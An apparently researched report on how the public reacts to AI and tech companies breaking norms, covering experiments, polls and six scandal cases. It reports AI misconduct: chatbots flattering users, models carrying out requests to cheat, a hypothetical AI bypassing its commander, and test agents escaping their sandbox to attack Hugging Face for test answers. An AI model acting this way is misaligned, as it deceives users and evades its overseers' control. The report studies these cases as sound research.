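Experiments can show how people respond to a machine that actually misleads them, rather than one they are asked to imagine. Turkish ice cream sellers are known for teasing customers by offering a cone and then whisking it out of reach. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with a model cone. Each of the 90 people in the analysed sample received the cone twice, in random order, once directly and once after five tricks. Nobody had told them to expect teasing.

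People found the teasing robot more deceptive, but also more enjoyable, engaging and competent. They still trusted it less, rating it lower on reliability, ethics, transparency, benevolence and safety.

Participants who managed to take the cone from the teasing robot felt no safer than those who failed. Overall, participants also would not have paid more for an ice cream from the teasing robot than for one handed over directly. The group that had experienced the longest routine offered $9.87 on average, compared with $4.59 for the direct handover, but answers varied so much that this difference may mean little.

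A study in which a robot played a trick with an ice cream cone shows that someone can enjoy a deception and still think less of the deceiver. High enjoyment ratings are therefore weak evidence that users approve of how a product treats them. However, the study recorded only first impressions, few people would call the trick seriously wrong, and everyone could see what the robot was doing.

### Flattery that users do not notice

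Flattery by chatbots is a more realistic case, because users like it and often cannot tell when it is happening. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it was in 11 AI models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models' answers described the writer as not at fault in 51% of them.

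The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering version changed participants' average ratings.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
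|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Flattery pleases the user but may harm her if she wanted honest advice and came away with a mistaken view of her own behaviour. It may also harm someone who never used the chatbot, such as a friend who does not get an apology. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

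Participants did not knowingly accept deception in exchange for self-esteem, although the result can look that way. They described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other one, so their wish to use it again does not show that they would excuse the deception. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may change their minds once they can see the flattery, as they would about a friend whose compliments turned out to be insincere. The researchers told participants about the set-up only after collecting the ratings.

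The comparison in the second experiment also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The researchers told the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather return to a chatbot that flatters them than one that scolds them, and a tactful, honest chatbot might have done better. The first experiment has less of this problem because its critical response matched what most human readers thought.

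The robot and chatbot experiments suggest that moral trust depends more on whether people can see a deception than on whether they enjoy it. Both deceptions raised enjoyment or satisfaction, but moral trust fell when people could see the deception and rose when they could not. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it would mean that a company can keep users happy with a deception for as long as it stays hidden. Companies that train their models on users' ratings may encourage flattery without intending to.

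### Dishonesty that pays the user

In other cases, the user takes part in the deception and someone else bears the loss. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest player could expect about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would get 60.

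When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The researchers randomly assigned others to have a machine report for them, and varied how they gave it instructions:

| How people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote exact rules for what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

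The money at stake was the same in every group, so the size of the benefit cannot explain why honesty fell from 95% to 15%. The groups differed in how explicitly people had to ask for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never told the machine to cheat. The price at which people will accept dishonesty, like the price they put on privacy, seems to depend heavily on how the choice is presented.

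In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how each had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Dishonesty can therefore make a product more appealing when it cheats on the user's behalf.

Cheating in the die game costs the researchers money but has no other obvious victim. Köbis and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which participants owed a 35% tax on money they earned, with the tax going to the Red Cross. People instructing an AI model intended it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% when they instructed another person. Most were fairly honest in both cases, perhaps because they had to write their instructions in words, or because they cared about the charity.

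The human agents who received such instructions carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The human refusals show that many people will give up a payment rather than lie for someone else, while others in the same experiments requested lies.

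Outsiders do not seem to excuse selfishness just because an AI suggested it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people punished others for acting on advice, about equally whether the adviser was an AI or a human. A company whose product helps users at other people's expense may therefore keep its customers but anger everyone else.

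A machine could also deceive people for their own good. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, considered self-driving cars that display their intentions to other drivers. Such a car might signal that it will go first at a junction and then give way, so that a hesitant driver makes a clear decision. In their model, successful deception made the encounter safer in 40 of 484 cases (8.3%), and a driving-simulator experiment supported the result.

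Here the driver whom the car deceives also receives the benefit, which makes forgiveness most likely. But Liu and colleagues studied whether the deception would make driving safer, not whether drivers would accept it. They also found that when participants had little trust in the displays, using them made encounters less efficient. If drivers learned that some signals were false, they might stop relying on the true ones too, and the policy could do more harm than good.

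### How much control people hand over

People are willing to let AI make some decisions for them but much less willing to let it make others. In the American survey, using AI to trade stocks for oneself scored 4.00 out of 6, although 78% of raters called it risky. Letting it decide where to live and which home to buy scored 4.36. Relying on AI to choose which friends to keep scored only 2.21, and to decide how to vote, 2.11.

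Reduced accountability hardly affected the ratings of personal uses but significantly lowered those of organisational uses. People seem fairly relaxed about individuals handing their own decisions to AI, but much less so about a court or an employer handing over decisions about other people. Letting AI set criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85, among the lowest ratings.

German respondents made a similar distinction within medicine. On a scale from −100 to +100, they rated AI that makes diagnoses at +16.0 and AI that decides on treatments at −15.1. They also saw AI that decides on treatments as less useful and riskier, so it is hard to tell how much they objected to the loss of control itself. AI that humans can no longer control scored −45.8, close to AI that makes hiring and firing decisions (−45.5). When asked what the main focus of AI governance should be, 45.3% chose human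 control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

There is less evidence on what people do when they can hand over a task. In one version of the die game, Köbis and colleagues let participants report the rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a machine, and only about half delegated. In the later experiments, participants tried both, and 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Reporting ten die rolls is tedious but quick, so the machine saved them little effort. People might feel differently about an agent that saves them a week of work.

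These ratings and choices all concern control that people knowingly give to an AI, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to an AI that takes more control than they gave it.

### When an AI acts without permission

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of unauthorised action. Banks interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts, some of whom did not use chatbots. Banks showed them imaginary conversations with an AI system and asked whether its behaviour was good or bad.

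In one of these, a soldier asks an AI to analyse the weather and advise whether to advance. The AI does the analysis successfully but bypasses the soldier and sends its advice to senior officers, saying that its analysis is superior and that the commander's approval does not matter. Of the 28 participants, 20 called this bad behaviour. Five had mixed feelings, mostly because they thought the AI might be right to act for the sake of safety.

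Most people did not think that doing the job well excused the AI, though a few hesitated when the benefit was saving lives. This fits the research on protected values, in which people made more exceptions to save lives than for economic gain. Few AI products could justify an unauthorised purchase or email on the grounds that it saved lives.

The interviews support only a modest conclusion. The sample was small and leaned liberal, and the AI was arrogant as well as disobedient, so some participants may have objected to its manner. Banks also did not show anyone a version in which the analysis was wrong, so the interviews cannot establish whether the good result softened participants' objections.

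Participants brought up smaller intrusions without prompting. When they described how they used AI, they complained about its invasiveness as often as its inaccuracy, with six mentions each. One said that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, "feels very needy" and kept appearing where she did not want it. The people who complained may have kept using the software, especially where an employer had installed it.

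A better experiment would vary both the agent's permission and its success, to test whether people mind a lack of permission less when the agent succeeds. It should also survey the people affected by the agent's action, because research on delegated cheating suggests that users may be happy to keep an agent that breaks rules on their behalf.

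## Has wider use made the public more tolerant of AI?

Most experiments on AI record first reactions, but people may object less to an AI system's conduct after they have used it for a while and gained from it. If so, opinion should have improved as AI spread. In the United States, polls that have repeated some questions for several years show little sign of this.

### Rising use, steady concern

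In February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 people reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The two figures are not quite comparable. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The 2026 figure counts people who say they ever *use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might count as a user only in the 2024 survey, so the new wording may hide some of the growth.

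Other polls leave little doubt that use has grown. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which gives results for the same question on three dates in 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April to 38% in November.

Pew has also asked Americans every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited. The table combines the answers, from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, with the share of adults who use ChatGPT:

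| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not yet released | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | not asked | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of adults who are mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out. It has hardly changed since then, although the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled.

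*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two Swiss surveys of about 1,500 people each, one from early 2022 and the other from the summer of 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios, and people wanted more human oversight. Many people may not have thought much about AI before ChatGPT.

Opinion has moved more in Gallup's surveys. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). AI use kept growing throughout, so it cannot explain both the improvement and the reversal, although the first two years alone would fit the view that familiarity breeds tolerance.

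In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans but rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The parties were more divided over whether the government can regulate AI. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) suggests that this division may reflect the change of president. If views of AI companies also depend on which party is in power, better products will do little to change them.

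### Useful to me, bad for society

Most chatbot users seem to benefit. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so about three in five users must have found them helpful for productivity.

The usefulness of AI tools has not led to a favourable view of AI's wider effects. Only 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected it to be bad. People were somewhat less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives (23% positive and 31% negative). They were more pessimistic about privacy, with 71% expecting AI to make their personal information less secure and only 3% more secure.

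Some people must therefore be using a technology they think endangers their data. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 71% expect their data to become less secure, at least 20% (49 + 71 − 100) do both, or about two in five users. Some of them may be resigned to the risk.

Six in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Most non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year.

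### Why young adults are more negative

Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots and also the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 48% of them expected AI to harm society, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 and over.

Heavy use probably doesn't explain young adults' pessimism, because people in their 30s and 40s now use chatbots about as much and are less negative. Older people are more often unsure, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because young adults are no more likely than others to expect AI to be good for society (14%).

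Concern about jobs is a more plausible explanation. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

But Gallup found that people aged 45 to 59 were even more likely to expect job losses (84%), whereas Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs. Perhaps young adults take the prospect more personally because most of their careers are ahead of them. Creativity may matter too, since young adults are almost evenly divided on whether chatbots help or hurt their creativity, while among all adults about twice as many say they help as say they hurt.

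A student who expects AI to take the job she is training for has good reason to learn to use it, so her use of a chatbot might be a response to that threat rather than a sign that she no longer minds it.

### What people want done about AI

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five random-sample surveys and finds that more people were negative than positive about AI in all of them. The favourable share depends heavily on the question. When Pew offered a middle answer, only 9% said they were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% chose good and 55% chose harm.

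Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control.

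In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Unlike many questions about regulation, this one includes a possible downside, though respondents may not have seen slower development that way.

People who expect large benefits from AI often want more regulation too. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). Among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the same, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Enthusiasm seems to reduce the demand for regulation, but a company cannot assume that its keenest supporters will oppose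 new rules.

Regulation may win support in a poll more easily than it decides an election. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many voters who want stricter rules may see no clear way to vote for them.

### More favourable views abroad

The American pattern is unusual. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in a Gallup and Microsoft survey, more people had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Positive feelings were generally more common in countries where more people used AI, though several wealthy Western countries were among the most worried.

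Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) likewise places the countries most excited about AI in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. But in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, Brazil was among the most worried, with about half of adults mainly concerned, according to IT-Online. So Latin America is not uniformly enthusiastic, at least not on every question.

Excitement and worry can also grow together. Worldwide, the share of people who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

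These surveys show that widespread use of AI and favourable opinion of it can go together, which American polls alone might make readers doubt. They don't show that use produced the favourable opinion, because countries also differ in how much people trust their governments, how fast their economies are growing and what the news says about AI.

### Do people like AI because they use it?

The best evidence that benefits make people more tolerant of AI is that frequent users usually view it more favourably than other people do. In the Gallup survey, they tended to trust it more, feel more positive about it and expect more good from it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) also found in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they had used a tool such as ChatGPT.

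But people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the direction of causation was "the biggest unanswered question". *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) makes the same point about Pew's data.

Suppose 12 in every 100 people are enthusiasts, and they are the first to use chatbots. When 30 people use chatbots, 12 of them (40%) are enthusiasts, and no non-users are. When 50 people do, 12 of them (24%) are enthusiasts. Users are more favourable than non-users at both times, even though using a chatbot has not changed anyone's mind.

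If use did change minds, total enthusiasm should grow as use spreads. Suppose instead that using a chatbot raises a person's chance of being mainly excited about AI from 5% to 25%. With use at 33% and then 49%, as in Pew's surveys, the share of excited adults would be

(0.33 × 25%) + (0.67 × 5%) = 11.6%

(0.49 × 25%) + (0.51 × 5%) = 14.8%

Pew's actual figure fell from 11% to 9%. Use may still have an effect, because even this fairly strong one would have added only about 3 percentage points, which worries about jobs or safety could easily have cancelled out. But the fall suggests that a company should not expect the spread of its product to improve public opinion by much.

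Comparisons between groups are also inconclusive. Asian Americans use chatbots more than other Americans do and are the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's survey to expect more good than harm from AI in their own lives (41% to 20%). Women trailed men in chatbot use by 11 points in 2024 and are now about as likely to use them, but they remain more negative about AI than men are.

### Do good examples win people over?

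In a Morning Consult poll from September 2026, the share of 1,522 American adults who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55% after they saw 65 real examples of AI doing something useful (Scribner, 2026, *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*). The most persuasive examples included a tool that spotted pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis, a hospital system that cut sepsis deaths by about 20%, and software that caught fraud before any money left an account.

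A 14-point increase is too large to be sampling error. It fits Amodei's view that real cures would do more than promises, and the research on protected values, in which people excused more for the sake of saving lives than for economic gains.

However, Scribner mentions no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from learning about the benefits. People who have just read dozens of success stories, and have said whether the stories make them trust AI more, can guess what the pollster is interested in. They may give a higher rating to be consistent with their earlier answers, or because no failures are fresh in their minds. A better test would randomly assign some people to read about something else and others to read about both successes and failures.

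The poll also ran for only two days, and Scribner mentions no follow-up. Outside a survey, people hear about AI's failures as well, and that news might reverse the increase.

Even a lasting rise in trust would not mean that people forgive AI systems for violating norms. None of the examples Scribner describes involves an AI system deceiving anyone or exceeding its permission. To test whether the sepsis system's success made people more forgiving, researchers would have to tell some of them that it had also, for example, read patients' records without consent.

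### Experiments that vary exposure

Researchers can avoid self-selection among AI users by assigning access at random. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) did this on a social media platform, giving groups different AI tools, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies. Participants answered questions about AI before and after the experiment.

In one analysis of how their answers changed, none of the four tools had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from −0.125 to 0.229, each with a standard error of about 0.125, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in either direction. A tool that comments on people's posts also benefits them much less than an assistant that saves them several hours a week.

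A stronger experiment would give a random group of non-users free access to a good assistant for several months and compare their attitudes with those of people still waiting for access. It should measure trust and views on privacy, regulation and specific violations separately, because access might make people more confident in AI's accuracy without changing their minds about whether a company may read their messages. Gallup's international survey could not have shown such a difference, because it measured trust only in the accuracy of AI's information.

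### Would sharing the gains help?

People may value AI's benefits less if they expect someone else to receive them. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents tended to think high earners and technology companies would gain while low-paid workers were at risk, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

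If this is why people object, sharing the gains might win some of them over. A survey experiment could test this by telling a random half of respondents that a tax on AI companies would fund a yearly dividend for every citizen, then asking all respondents for their views on AI. Direct evidence is scarce. The failed offers to towns near planned data centres are a poor substitute because residents would also have had to live beside the buildings.

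RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll that tested how financial losses affect support for a new local data centre. Support was 37% when the question mentioned no cost, 23% if the data centre would raise people's energy bills by $5 a month, and 12% if it would raise them by $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 points, while the next $45 reduced it by only another 11. Many people seem to object to paying anything towards an AI company's costs, perhaps because they think it unfair. Because of loss aversion, taking $5 off their bills would probably raise support by fewer than 14 points.

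## What happened after companies were caught breaking norms?

The six cases below cover how customers, partners and regulators responded to news that a company had done something people object to. The cases are famous ones, so they cannot show how often users leave or governments intervene. Famous cases should exaggerate how strongly people react, because most violations probably never become public and those that cause no outcry are soon forgotten. The six cases also mostly involve very large companies, which may be unusually hard to leave.

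### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook offered people a free way to keep up with their friends. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz app, which also collected their friends' data, and Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. Facebook had learned of this in 2015 but had not told the people affected.

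The Ponemon Institute, which surveys people about privacy, found that the share of users who thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But Facebook's daily users rose from 1.45 billion in March 2018 to 1.52 billion in December. The number in Europe dipped from 282 million to 278 million and then recovered, and a new European privacy law may have caused part of the dip.

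Some people did cut back. In a Pew survey that summer, 42% of adult American users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. But the question also covered the months before the scandal, and someone who deletes the app can still use the website.

A few advertisers paused their spending, but Facebook's revenue grew by 37% in 2018, to about $56 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not announce a penalty until July 2019, 16 months after the story broke. The penalty was $5 billion, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

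### General Motors and driving data

General Motors' (GM) Smart Driver feature gave drivers feedback on habits such as hard braking. In March 2024, the *New York Times* reported that GM was also passing the data to two brokers, LexisNexis and Verisk, which sold reports to insurers. Some drivers found out only when their premiums went up. By contrast, the drivers who accepted monitoring from their insurer in return for a discount had agreed to that exchange.

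GM stopped sharing data with both brokers within two weeks and soon closed Smart Driver. Texas sued the company in August 2024. The FTC accused GM of enrolling drivers through a misleading process. It proposed an order in January 2025 and finalized it a year later. The order bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years but imposes no fine.

GM's American sales rose by about 4% in 2024, but that is a poor measure of whether customers forgave the company. Most owners were not due to buy a car that year, and a driver who was furious about the data would still have needed her car. There is also no good before-and-after measure of trust in GM.

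### Ring's lost dogs

Ring, Amazon's home camera company, advertised a feature called Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026. A family uploads a photo of a lost dog, and AI looks for the dog in footage from participating neighbours' outdoor cameras. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told pogueman in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad* that more than 100 customers had got their dogs back in the first 90 days.

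Many viewers thought about what else the cameras could find. 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* called the feature "horrifyingly dystopian", and other critics pointed out that the same technology could track people, including passers-by who had never bought a camera or agreed to anything. Unlike Facebook and GM, Ring faced objections mainly to what its technology might do next.

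Four days after the game, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells networks of number-plate cameras to police. According to Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, and Ring did not give the advertisement as its reason. The company said the integration would have taken more time and resources than it expected. The timing makes public pressure a likely cause, but Ring gave up little. The integration had never gone live, and Ring kept both Search Party, according to DW, and Community Requests, which police use to request footage, according to the Daily Dot.

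Flock lost more than Ring did, although it had no part in the advertisement. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at least 30 cities have cancelled contracts with Flock since the start of 2025. Some of these cancellations came before the Super Bowl and had other causes. Santa Cruz, California, for example, cancelled its contract after learning that Flock's system let agencies outside the state search its data. The 30 cities are about 0.6% of the more than 5,000 American cities where Flock operates.

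There is little evidence of how Ring's own customers reacted. KOA's *ABC Reporter Mike Dobuski on Ring Doorbell Super Bowl commercial fallout* (2026) mentions that some removed their cameras but gives no number. Siminoff told Gioino he was not sure how far the controversy had spread beyond social media. He has an obvious interest in doubting that it spread far, but nobody has published figures that contradict him. The legal response was slight. Ring gave up the partnership without any new law, and Senator Markey's office (2026) welcomed its end.

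### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense because it would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). The deal did not change how useful ChatGPT was. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, so users were objecting to what they feared the deal would allow and to OpenAI's association with the department.

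This case has the best data on use. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews rose by 775%. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

The 295% rise in deletions was an increase from a small number. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes an app on a given day, a 295% rise means that about four do. Daily American users of the app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, yet Lee reports that the total was only 2% below its level a week earlier. Some of the fall may have been the ordinary difference between a weekday and a weekend. Sensor Tower also put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so a loss that was tiny relative to ChatGPT's audience was a large gain for Claude.

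The campaign group QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, this included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. The loss of paying customers could have mattered more, because OpenAI has only a little over 50 million subscribers, but nobody knows how many of the 2.5 million were paying.

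Within days, Sam Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The protest may have led to a change in the terms, though not an end to the deal.

By June, the ChatGPT app had reached a billion monthly users faster than any app before it (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*). That same month, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The boycott is probably not the main reason for that drop. Before the deal, Fortune (2026) had already reported that ChatGPT's web traffic fell by about 6% in December 2025 while traffic to Google's Gemini grew by 28%.

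### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok edit it to show her in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This entertained the users who made the requests but harmed the people pictured, who had no say in it.

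Users do not seem to have left Grok over the scandal. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from about 14% in December to about 18% in January. Its share had already been growing quickly for a year, so the scandal may not have caused the rise, although some people may have come for the feature that provoked the outrage.

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse instead of ending it. It then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

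By contrast, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 12 January, in the middle of the scandal, that the Pentagon, a large partner, would bring Grok into its own networks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The public was offered the least in the clearest case of unauthorised action by AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents running on them got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They got into five of its customers' datasets.

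Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it found out from Hugging Face.

ChatGPT kept growing. It had close to a billion weekly users at the end of July (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), and Altman put the figure at 1.2 billion on 29 September (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). It added about 200 million users in the two months after the break-in, compared with roughly 100 million in the five months before it.

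Totals like these can hide how many people left. Suppose a product with a billion users would have gained 230 million in two months, but 30 million quit in disgust. The company would still announce 1.2 billion users. The totals do show that more people joined than left.

Polls are less helpful. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll that came after the break-in, but an Economist/YouGov poll had already found a majority with that view in May, two months before the break-in. Measuring the break-in's effect on trust would require asking the same question about OpenAI shortly before and shortly after it, and no pollster seems to have published such a comparison.

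The company's partners mostly carried on. Within weeks, Nvidia and dozens of other firms formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them also signed a letter asking the government not to ban AI models that anyone can download, as did OpenAI. Perrigo describes this as a fight over open-source AI. By the autumn, OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*.

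OpenAI made costly changes. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) reports that during this second pause OpenAI launched more than 20 products, including Dots, an assistant that works in the background, but held back its newest flagship model over security concerns. OpenAI was evidently confident that customers would trust it with their agents even though it had just lost control of its own.

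California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had told the public about only 27 incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

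The fines alone may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It wants the court to order changes to how the company works, which would probably matter more than the fines.

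On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Close substitute for users | Who was harmed or at risk | Hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
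| Facebook | No | Users and their friends | Yes |
| GM | Not without a new car | Customers | Yes |
| Ring | Yes, but it means new hardware | Mostly passers-by | No |
| ChatGPT and the Pentagon | Yes | Possible targets of surveillance or weapons | No |
| Grok | Yes | Mostly outsiders | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Outsiders | Yes |

Having an alternative seems to help people leave a product, but it is not enough. ChatGPT had much the same rivals in July as in February, yet news reports describe a rush to delete the app only in February. One difference is that in February Anthropic had just refused, at some loss to itself, to do what users were angry about, so switching to Claude let them take a side. After the break-in, no rival looked as blameless, and a user who thinks every company's agents might escape has little reason to switch. OpenAI could say that other laboratories had the same problem,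 and the Commission's reported plans included Anthropic.

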